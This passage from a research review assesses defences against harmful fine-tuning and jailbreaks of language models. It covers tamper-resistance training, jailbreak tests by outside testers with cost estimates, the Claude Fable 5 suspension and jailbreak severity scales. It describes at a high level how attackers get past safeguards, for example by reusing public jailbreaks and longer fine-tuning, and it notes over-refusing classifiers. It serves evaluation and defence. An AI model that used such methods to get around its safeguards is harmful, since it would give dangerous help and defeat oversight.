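Deeb and Roger reached a similar result for RepNoise on a model that its developers supplied. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. TAR's case is less clear-cut because its developers had already shown that it fails against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Repeating that attack would therefore confirm what their paper reported.

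#### Fifteen defenses and 72 attacks

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defenses of this kind by what they train the model to do.

| Approach | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Keep the model safe under small changes to its weights or internal states | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Scramble the internal states that harmful text produces | RepNoise, KT-IPA (which also simulates attacks) |
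| Simulate a short attack and train against its result | TAR, Booster, MLAC, Antibody, CTRAP |
| Tie harmful ability to general ability, so that harmful training ruins the model | SEAM, SDD |

CTRAP combines the last two approaches: it simulates an attack and then trains the attacked model to break down.

All fifteen defenses rely on limited assumptions about the attacker. Booster, for example, simulates one attack step, which gives little assurance that it will still work at step 3,000. Zloczower and colleagues tested this by training models protected by six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on harmful examples for longer than usual. They used four open-weight models and three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, for 72 runs in total. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. At 21 points during each run, they gave the model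 1,000 harmful prompts, and StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. Counting the runs that got worse treats a tiny increase the same as a total collapse, so it is more informative to compare defended models with undefended ones after the same attack. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended one. But VAA, which gives extra weight in safety training to the examples that a trial attack makes the model forget, kept harmfulness low on Zephyr. Some other attacks made the model more harmful only by damaging its general ability, which made it less useful to an attacker.

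Each run used a single seed, and the results for RepNoise and TAR, which were not among the six, show how much a seed can matter. VAA's success on Zephyr could be luck, and so could some of the failures. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove biological knowledge, so the team also had to adapt it to keep a model from answering harmful requests.

#### A critique that its authors revised

Zloczower and colleagues first posted their paper in May 2026. By the fourth version, in October, they had changed its title and central claim.

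According to an earlier version, the defenses could survive an attacker who trained the model only on harmful answers, but failed against one who also trained it to stay useful. That version reported that the combined attack raised every defended model's share of harmful answers by 20 to 74 percentage points, and concluded that developers should test every new defense against it.

The October version no longer relies on a clever attack and reports that the plain one also works if the attacker trains for longer. This is worse for the defenses in one respect, because anyone can train for longer. The version nevertheless concludes more mildly that the defenses can delay or disrupt an attack, but that their resistance fades "in most cases".

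The two versions are hard to combine because they score harm differently and use different setups. The earlier one used three models and three seeds, while the later one used four models and one seed. The repeated seeds revealed variation that a single run would miss. For VAA on Qwen3-8B, the earlier version reports an average increase of 24 points with a standard deviation of 28.5, so the defense apparently held in some runs and collapsed in others. A count of breaks based on the earlier version would record all 16 defended models as failures. Counting breaks in the October version is harder and requires a rule for what counts as holding.

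### The defenders' case

Developers have responded by training models against stronger simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates an attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without δ added, by minimizing αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ), where L is the loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. After 1,000 of these training steps, it simulates a new attack, and it repeats the cycle 15 times. TAR simulates a new attack for every update, so using long attacks takes a great deal of compute. PATCHER reuses each δ, and its basic version takes a little over twice as long as plain safety training.

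PATCHER's developers attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning all of its weights on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. They repeated the attack with harmful examples from three different sources and measured the attack success rate on harmful requests from AdvBench. One of the sources was BeaverTails, and the developers had already trained PATCHER against attacks that used other examples from it.

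| Defense | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's improvement on BeaverTails is large, but most of it disappears on Toxic-DPO, a dataset PATCHER was not trained on. This matters because an attacker can choose the source of the fine-tuning data. PATCHER's protection also weakens as the attacker uses more examples.

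The default attack on PATCHER was fairly mild compared with those in the 72-run experiment. It showed the model harmful examples about 1,600 times, counting repeats, while each run by Zloczower and colleagues did so 27,000 times. The comparison isn't exact, because that team trained only a small set of added weights. PATCHER's developers report that it also withstood attacks with other numbers of steps and other mixtures of data. But TAR and RepNoise also looked good in their developers' tests, and this paper doesn't show how PATCHER would do against a team that wanted to break it.

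In the same table, two older defenses, TAR and Vaccine, did worse than plain safety training on all three sources. Taken at face value, this is a reversal-type result, since plain safety training is the lesser alternative. But it comes from the developers of a competing method, who may not have found the best settings for either defense on this model.

#### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also filter hazardous material out of the data before training. In principle, this avoids the dispute over whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it, since retraining can't uncover what the model never learned. The birthday experiment illustrates this on a small scale. A model that had never seen the birthdays stayed near the guessing rate however Deeb and Roger retrained it on other birthdays, while models that had learned real facts in pretraining and then "unlearned" them recovered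 most of those facts after retraining.

Deeb and Roger nonetheless call filtering impractical, because pretraining datasets are so large and the developer would have to run pretraining again. Łucki and colleagues likewise think it nearly impossible to find every dangerous document. The cost of a second pretraining run is a good reason not to filter for a model that already exists, but it doesn't apply to a model that a developer is about to train anyway. Missing some documents matters too, but an imperfect filter can still leave a model with much less dangerous knowledge than unlearning does.

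Even if filtering is done carefully, someone who has the missing documents can fine-tune the model on them. In the earlier version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues also warn that leaving harmful material out of training makes models less useful, and that attackers can teach it back. How much usefulness is lost depends largely on how narrow the material is. Leaving out instructions for enhancing pathogens should affect most users very little, while leaving out everything relevant to cyberattacks would also remove much of the material on computer security.

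#### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Deeb and Roger concede that leaving knowledge in a model's weights may be safe if the knowledge is hard enough to reach. This argument is strongest for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Attackers can't run the ten-example fine-tuning that undid RMU unless the company lets them, and the company can add other safeguards and fix weaknesses as it finds them.

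A defense against fine-tuning is much weaker once the model's weights are public. Zloczower and colleagues point out that nothing enforces a defense after release, and the developer can't recall the copies. A defense that lengthens retraining from minutes to days will stop people with little skill or patience, but only until somebody more determined does the work and posts the retrained model for others to download. To judge such a defense, a buyer or regulator would want to know how much data, computing and expertise the least demanding successful attack took, which an attack success rate after a fixed number of steps doesn't show.

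## The record of safeguards on deployed models

Outside testers can measure how much work it takes to get past the safeguards on a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Several organizations now publish that figure in hours or dollars. They attack the products people use, with every layer of safeguards switched on, whereas academic teams such as McKenzie and colleagues have mostly tested pipelines they built themselves. But outside testers rarely know exactly which safeguards they are attacking, and the company may change them the following week.

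### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic protects Claude with Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests and Claude's answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what to allow and what to block. It might allow questions about household chemicals and block questions about making a nerve agent. Anthropic trains the classifiers on large numbers of example conversations that language models write based on the list.

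Anthropic tested the classifiers by offering bounties to people who could get past them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the classifiers withstood over 3,700 hours of human attack, and only one attack fully succeeded. That is a strong result, but the total combines all participants' hours. A few hundred people who each gave up after a day or two would produce thousands of hours without showing what one expert could do in a month.

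Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and had an improved version by January 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that attackers found no universal jailbreak against the new version in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they did find narrower ones. The new version may well be stronger, but luck alone could easily explain the drop from one success to none. At the earlier rate of one success per 3,700 hours, the expected number in 1,700 hours is 0.46, and the chance of seeing none is e^−0.46, or about 63%.

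In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an automated attack had produced a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers. The institute noted that it had used accounts exempt from bans, and that a company would probably ban an ordinary account that triggered so many flags. It also noted that the attack took months of research, while Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers.

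Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met the standard in its own bounty program, so it seems fair to count this as a break of the classifiers alone. This doesn't show that the attack would have beaten the full set of safeguards, which also includes banning suspicious accounts.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. The main benefit of the safeguards was therefore delay, since they made little difference to the answers once an expert had a jailbreak.

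The time needed to jailbreak a model varied a great deal. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak and took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The Institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

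The 40-fold difference compares only two systems, though people sometimes cite it as the rate at which safeguards are improving. The Institute doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different companies, and it found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. The Institute also tested them on one of the most heavily defended subjects. Jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful requests were often much easier to find, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

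Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defenses matters most.

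The Institute's newer results don't continue the 40-fold trend. CNAS reports that the Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Claude Fable 5, released that June, the Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the Institute's jailbreak was presumably narrower.

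A safeguard that took experts six hours to break in 2026 may still be stronger than one that took seven hours in 2025, because attackers had better methods by then. The time depends on both the attackers' methods and the safeguard's strength, so safeguards can improve a lot while the number of hours stays the same.

More recent figures, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. The tracker covers 54 models. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons requests was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, and Jain and colleagues found that attacks developed against one model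 often fail on another. An attacker who adapts to the model would probably succeed more often.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares companies' safeguards. In June and July 2026, the researchers ran the same attacks on the leading models of four developers. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

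The team tested the combinations in three stages, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats:

1. Each combination faced eight harmful requests in each of the five areas. It continued in an area only if at least half succeeded.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that area and again had to succeed on half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests for the area. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

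This definition of "universal" is fairly narrow because it requires only one area. An automated judge had to find each answer compliant, relevant and detailed enough, but nobody checked whether the information was correct.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
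| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimate) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimate) |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one area, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. The random and expert attacks mostly succeeded in the same areas, but the expert was better at exploiting them.

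#### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, meaning the cost of the tests divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they turned up. A real attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 jailbreaks for Grok share the same building blocks. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the bill for an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first success. This attacker screens each one on eight requests and gives only the promising ones a full test of 103. The expected cost is roughly:

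price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

Adjusted for near-duplicates, this came to $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that both Grok and Gemini broke for under $300 and that Grok's safeguards against cyberattacks broke for $24. Those figures appear to be simple averages. The more careful estimates are $206 for breaking Grok's cyberattack safeguards and more than $300 for breaking Gemini's safeguards in any area. Either amount is trivial for a terrorist group, so the difference matters mainly to people tracking the cost over time.

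The $14,000 is a statistical bound, because none of the team's 1,000 random picks worked. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, the chance that all 1,000 picks would fail is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 combinations on average, which the team converted into dollars. The bound is the same $14,200 for every model and area without a universal jailbreak, so it can't be used to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to an attacker who uses this toolkit at random, and a different method could be much cheaper.

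The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. About two months later, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found none with either the random or the expert combinations. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime. But Timm and colleagues also left out every attack that learns from the model's responses, because running such attacks on so many requests would have cost too much. A model with no universal jailbreak on this leaderboard may therefore still have one that an expert could find in a day.

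#### The biology results

The two weaker models may have done better in biology partly because the judge was too strict. People checked 600 of its decisions and found that it had missed 24% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The judge's strictness can't fully explain the result, since the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology under the same rules.

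Real defenses probably explain much of the result. When the team sent harmful biology requests without a jailbreak, Grok's system blocked more than 80% of them before the model wrote anything, and Gemini's blocked nearly all. Neither system blocked any cyberattack requests at that stage. Both companies seem to have built filters for biological weapons and done much less in other areas.

#### The Minimal Standard as a test

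FAR.AI also turned its collection of attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give harmful help in these areas in response to any known or easily discoverable jailbreak of the listed types. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require this of the AI systems they buy. The standard is meant to identify models that lack protection competitors already have, and passing it shows only that a model resists fixed, low-effort attacks.

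Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly failed, so their safeguards are weak. Under a strict definition, those safeguards are broken only if they fell short of what the developers had promised, and the leaderboard doesn't compare its results with any published claims.

### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

A fixed attack is sometimes enough to break a deployed model's safeguards. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May 2026. The model refused every direct request for harmful help, but it complied every time they used an unchanged jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2. The attack took about 15 minutes.

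Two attacks that the team prepared itself, in 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The leaderboard team later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of its harmful test requests.

DeepSeek could have found the problem by running a public jailbreak for its previous model on the new one, so these results are hard to blame on unusually clever attackers. The company could also have added a filter at any time to its own online service, which Struppek and colleagues used for their tests. As they point out, though, a developer can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

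### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organizations, for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5 uses the same model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. It is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep everyone else from using that ability.

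Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than in any previous release. The idea is that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers will reach harmless or borderline behavior before anything dangerous. Users get more refusals as a result. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

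Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the controls as the government's first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

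#### The dispute over severity

Anthropic at first described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and objected that it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, officials acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and take the model offline.

Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon for about two weeks. It reported that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the same exploit demonstration, including the older, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Some outside experts agreed that the government had overreacted. The security researcher Katie Moussouris called the behavior "the model working as intended" for cyberdefense in an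 article in *The Atlantic* (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked for vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

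The government's decision to lift the controls on June 30 doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic had blocked the technique by then. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement fits either side's account.

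#### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an improved classifier trained to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

Anthropic also opened a program for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks for review. It said it was setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and it promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Anthropic reports that testers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

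Anthropic later loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, on August 7, so that the model would hand fewer harmless questions to a weaker one. The change cut these handovers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The original settings had evidently interrupted many people who were asking about symptoms or lab results. The lower rate of handovers doesn't show whether the looser settings also let more harmful requests through.

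### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. A high score means that it would speed up even experts.
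- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

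The sum of the scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is.

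Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw shortly before that would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, that jailbreak would presumably be rated CJS-0 too. The scale could still be sound, but one party to the dispute drafted it just after the dispute ended, and its first criterion is the argument that party had been making.

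Measuring a jailbreak against the tools attackers already have makes sense when deciding how urgently to respond to it. It works less well for judging whether a safeguard is good, because the score also depends on other companies' safeguards. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and anyone can jailbreak the first for $100. A jailbreak of the second then adds little to what attackers can already do. It gets a low score even if the second company's safeguards have failed completely, and each company could play down its own weakness by pointing to the other's.

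Testing can also understate what a jailbreak could produce. A tester who stops after three minor vulnerabilities has not shown that the technique fails on serious ones. The breadth criterion partly addresses this, but only if someone tries the technique on harder targets.

CNAS proposes somewhat different criteria: how many kinds of requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting material is, how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique, and whether it still works over long conversations and agent tasks. Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent of the last criterion, which seems worth including because a real cyberattack usually takes many steps. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. In June, the comparison with other models came after the government had already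 acted.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Much like Anthropic's draft, it grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It is modeled on CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws.

### Whether Fable 5's safeguards broke

The Fable 5 episode was a withdrawal of the model, not of its safeguards, and a narrow jailbreak did not contradict Anthropic's main claim. The jailbreak does look like a small failure under the more detailed list, in Anthropic's post introducing the severity scale, of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list includes exploit development, without the exception it makes for finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find. By that standard, the classifiers should have blocked the exploit demonstration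 in Amazon's report, however harmless it was. Anthropic published the list only after the episode, so the report did not contradict a claim the company had already made.

The episode provides no evidence of a reversal, which would mean that Fable 5 was no safer with its classifiers than without them. Nobody reported such a comparison. Testers could have used Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. They could have given both models the same dangerous requests, with and without Amazon's technique, and measured how much the additional safeguards reduced harmful answers.

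### What outsiders don't see

Tests of deployed models are the best evidence of how much effort an attack on a real product takes. They are much less useful for estimating how often safeguards fail, because companies and testers choose what to make public. The UK AI Security Institute, which works closely with developers, did not name the systems in its 40-fold comparison. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a member of the Institute's team explains that jailbreaks look very easy on social media and may look very hard in companies' own papers. People post their successes, and companies have good reason to publicize the tests they pass.

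Researchers who find a jailbreak may also have nowhere to report it. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to do so. Even then, companies dispute how serious the findings are and decide for themselves when to act. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, so its researchers probably know of more failures than they can publish. Those business ties also give FAR.AI some reason to be tactful, although the leaderboard's results for Grok and Gemini are unfavorable.

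Deployed safeguards also keep changing. After the Institute shared its automated attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both developed countermeasures. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so its clean result doesn't apply to the version Amazon's researchers had attacked in June. Quick fixes are good for users, but they usually prevent outside teams from repeating earlier tests. By contrast, researchers who re-tested Circuit Breakers could download the exact model its developers had released.

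Testers almost never get to attack the same model with its safeguards off. Anthropic's own prompt injection figures for Claude Opus 4.6, with and without safeguards, are a rare exception. The leaderboard's baseline removes the jailbreak but leaves the safeguards in place.

The baseline gives some idea of whether the filters or the model stopped harmful requests. Fable 5's filters blocked all 360 before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked almost none of the chemical weapons requests, but the model nearly always declined them. Both systems have a perfect score against jailbreaks in that area, though the filters may have contributed little to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Only OpenAI could find out, by running the same attacks with the filters off.

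## Counting reversals among language model defenses

Outsiders can rarely switch off the safeguards on a commercial chatbot, but if a defense is available for anyone to download or rent, they can test a model with and without it. Nasr and colleagues did this for seven of the twelve defenses they studied. Those results are enough to work out how a count like Prasad and Cifu's would work for language models, and to try it on a few cases.

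### Adapting the medical protocol

The count would have six steps:

1. List every defense that appeared at chosen venues in chosen years.
2. Mark the ones that somebody had adopted, with the date and the evidence.
3. Look for later re-tests. A re-test counts if people other than the developers ran it, stayed within the defense's threat model and adapted their attacks to the defense.
4. Compare the defended model with the same model undefended, or with a simpler defense, at the same attacker budget.
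5. Have two people code each defense independently and a third settle disagreements.
6. Give each adopted defense one of four codes: reversal, reaffirmation, inconclusive or never re-tested.

The medical counts have no code for "never re-tested" because they start from trials. Starting from defenses keeps the untested ones in the denominator.

Researchers have already done parts of this for language models. For *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and narrowed more than 1,000 candidates to 72 papers. Two reviewers rated each paper independently and then discussed their disagreements, and a larger group settled the hard cases. The reviewers were looking for methodological mistakes, but the same procedure would work for failed defenses. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM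 Agents* (2026) comes closer to the list a count would need. It describes three Google Scholar searches that produced 41 papers on prompt injection defenses.

A list of papers would still miss some defenses that people use. Among the twelve that Nasr and colleagues re-tested, Prompt Sandwiching comes from an online guide, the Protect AI detector comes from a model download page, and Model Armor is a commercial product. The count would therefore also need a list drawn from vendors' documentation.

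Re-testers also need to know which model the developers used. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 papers they reviewed did not identify the model precisely enough. They ran 16 types of attack designed to extract a secret from two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version and 16.1% on the other. If a re-test uses a different version and finds a similar rise in attack success, the rise may have nothing to do with the defense.

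### Which re-tested defenses were in use

A defense that was never adopted, such as Circuit Breakers, can be broken but not reversed. Three other defenses in the twelve-defense study reached products or toolkits.

The evidence is strongest for Model Armor, which filters prompts and responses for Google Cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, it became part of Gemini Enterprise by default on September 16, 2025, a few weeks before the re-test appeared. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Model Armor's general release for Agent Gateway in June 2026. Since October 2026, Google Cloud has let organizations require Model Armor's filters in every new or updated template.

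Microsoft researchers developed Spotlighting. In March 2024, Microsoft launched Prompt Shields, a service for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*). It announced Spotlighting as a feature of that service at its Build conference in 2025. That July, the company listed Spotlighting among its own defenses (Microsoft, 2025), and it also recommends the feature to developers as one layer of several. But Spotlighting is off by default, according to Microsoft's documentation, and there is no public figure for how many customers turn it on.

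The only evidence that Prompt Guard was adopted is that Meta included it in LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit. This shows that people could easily use it, but not that they did. The medical coders required either a guideline or proof of use outside trials. Microsoft's advice to developers resembles a guideline, but Meta's decision to bundle its own detector probably meets neither requirement.

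Most of the known adoption of all three defenses also comes from the companies that built them. A Mozilla.ai toolkit supports Microsoft's service, according to the toolkit's documentation page *Azure Prompt Shields*. This is a sign of outside interest in the service as a whole, but it isn't evidence about Spotlighting.

### Coding four defenses

The coders would have to decide in advance how large a benefit is worth having, as the steering committee of the stockings trial did. Suppose they choose a reduction of 10 percentage points in the attack success rate. A defense would then count as reaffirmed if it achieves this on every model, reversed if it achieves it on none, and inconclusive if it achieves it on only some.

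The table applies this rule to the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, which was allowed up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios, with or without a defense. The figures show how many percentage points each defense lowered the attack's success rate by.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | 10 | 19 | 18 | 14 | Reaffirmation |
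| Spotlighting | 1 | 28 | 1 | −3 | Inconclusive |
| Prompt Guard | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Reversal, if adopted |
| Circuit Breakers | – | – | – | – | Not adopted |

Most people would call Model Armor broken, because the attack got past it in 56% to 90% of scenarios, but it does not count as a reversal. A defense is broken when it fails to do what was promised, but it is reversed only if it is no better than the alternative. Model Armor also outperformed Prompt Sandwiching, a much simpler defense, by 5 to 18 points.

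However, Model Armor would have failed on all four models if the coders had required 20 points instead of 10. It also lowered the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 6 to 15 points, which some operators would not accept for an average benefit of about 15 points.

Prompt Guard's average benefit was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points worse than no defense to 6 points better, which rules out the 10 points the coders wanted. The interval is rough because the same scenarios recur on all four models and the search varies from run to run. Two coders could easily disagree about whether anyone had adopted Prompt Guard. Even if they agreed that the result was a reversal, they might disagree about whether it was also a break, since Meta says the detector looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions, and many of the successful injections contained none.

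Spotlighting is difficult to classify because its results are mixed and because it has more than one version. Nasr and colleagues tested a version that marks text with special delimiters, but the feature Microsoft sells converts documents into base-64, an encoding that looks nothing like ordinary text. A coder could reasonably decide that nobody has re-tested the version customers use.

#### Holding the attacker's effort constant

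Nasr and colleagues' competition for human attackers would be a poor basis for coding reversals, because participants chose where to focus their effort. With Spotlighting in place, the share of successful submissions rose on four of six models and fell on two.

Even with equal budgets, attacks can have similar final success rates but need very different numbers of queries. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, so the ordinary Llama model is its undefended counterpart. The search succeeded against the ordinary model in 100% of scenarios and against Meta SecAlign in 96%, but the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. That increase would help an operator who blocks suspicious accounts after 20 attempts.

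### What the existing counts support

Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defenses in their study. If they had picked the twelve at random, one could be 95% confident that the true break rate for defenses in general is at least 78%. When the true rate is p, the chance that twelve randomly chosen defenses all break is p^12, which equals 5% when p = 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.78. The same calculation for the eight defenses that Zhan and colleagues broke gives at least 69%.

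But neither team chose defenses at random. Suppose developers have published 100 defenses and a team picks 12 and breaks them all. The break rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 12% to 100%, depending on how many of the other 88 would fail. Attacking the same 12 with a larger budget would not narrow that range.

The 41 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* give a more realistic denominator. Two of the twelve defenses were for jailbreaks and three had no paper, so at most seven could be on that list, or 17% of it. Other teams have tested some of the rest, and a few, such as Progent and CaMeL, mostly held up.

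In their review, Ulurmak and Kurban chose not to pool studies into a larger sample. They recorded each attack result with its target model, judge, attacker access and number of attempts, and avoided comparing figures when differences in these conditions changed what the figures measured.

Counting broken defenses requires care because results for the same defense can differ between studies. If a break means an attack success rate above 50%, PIGuard broke in the twelve-defense study (71%) but not against the weaker attacker in *AutoDojo* (28%). A simple total would also count the Protect AI detector three times, because it appears in both of these studies and in Zhan and colleagues' work.

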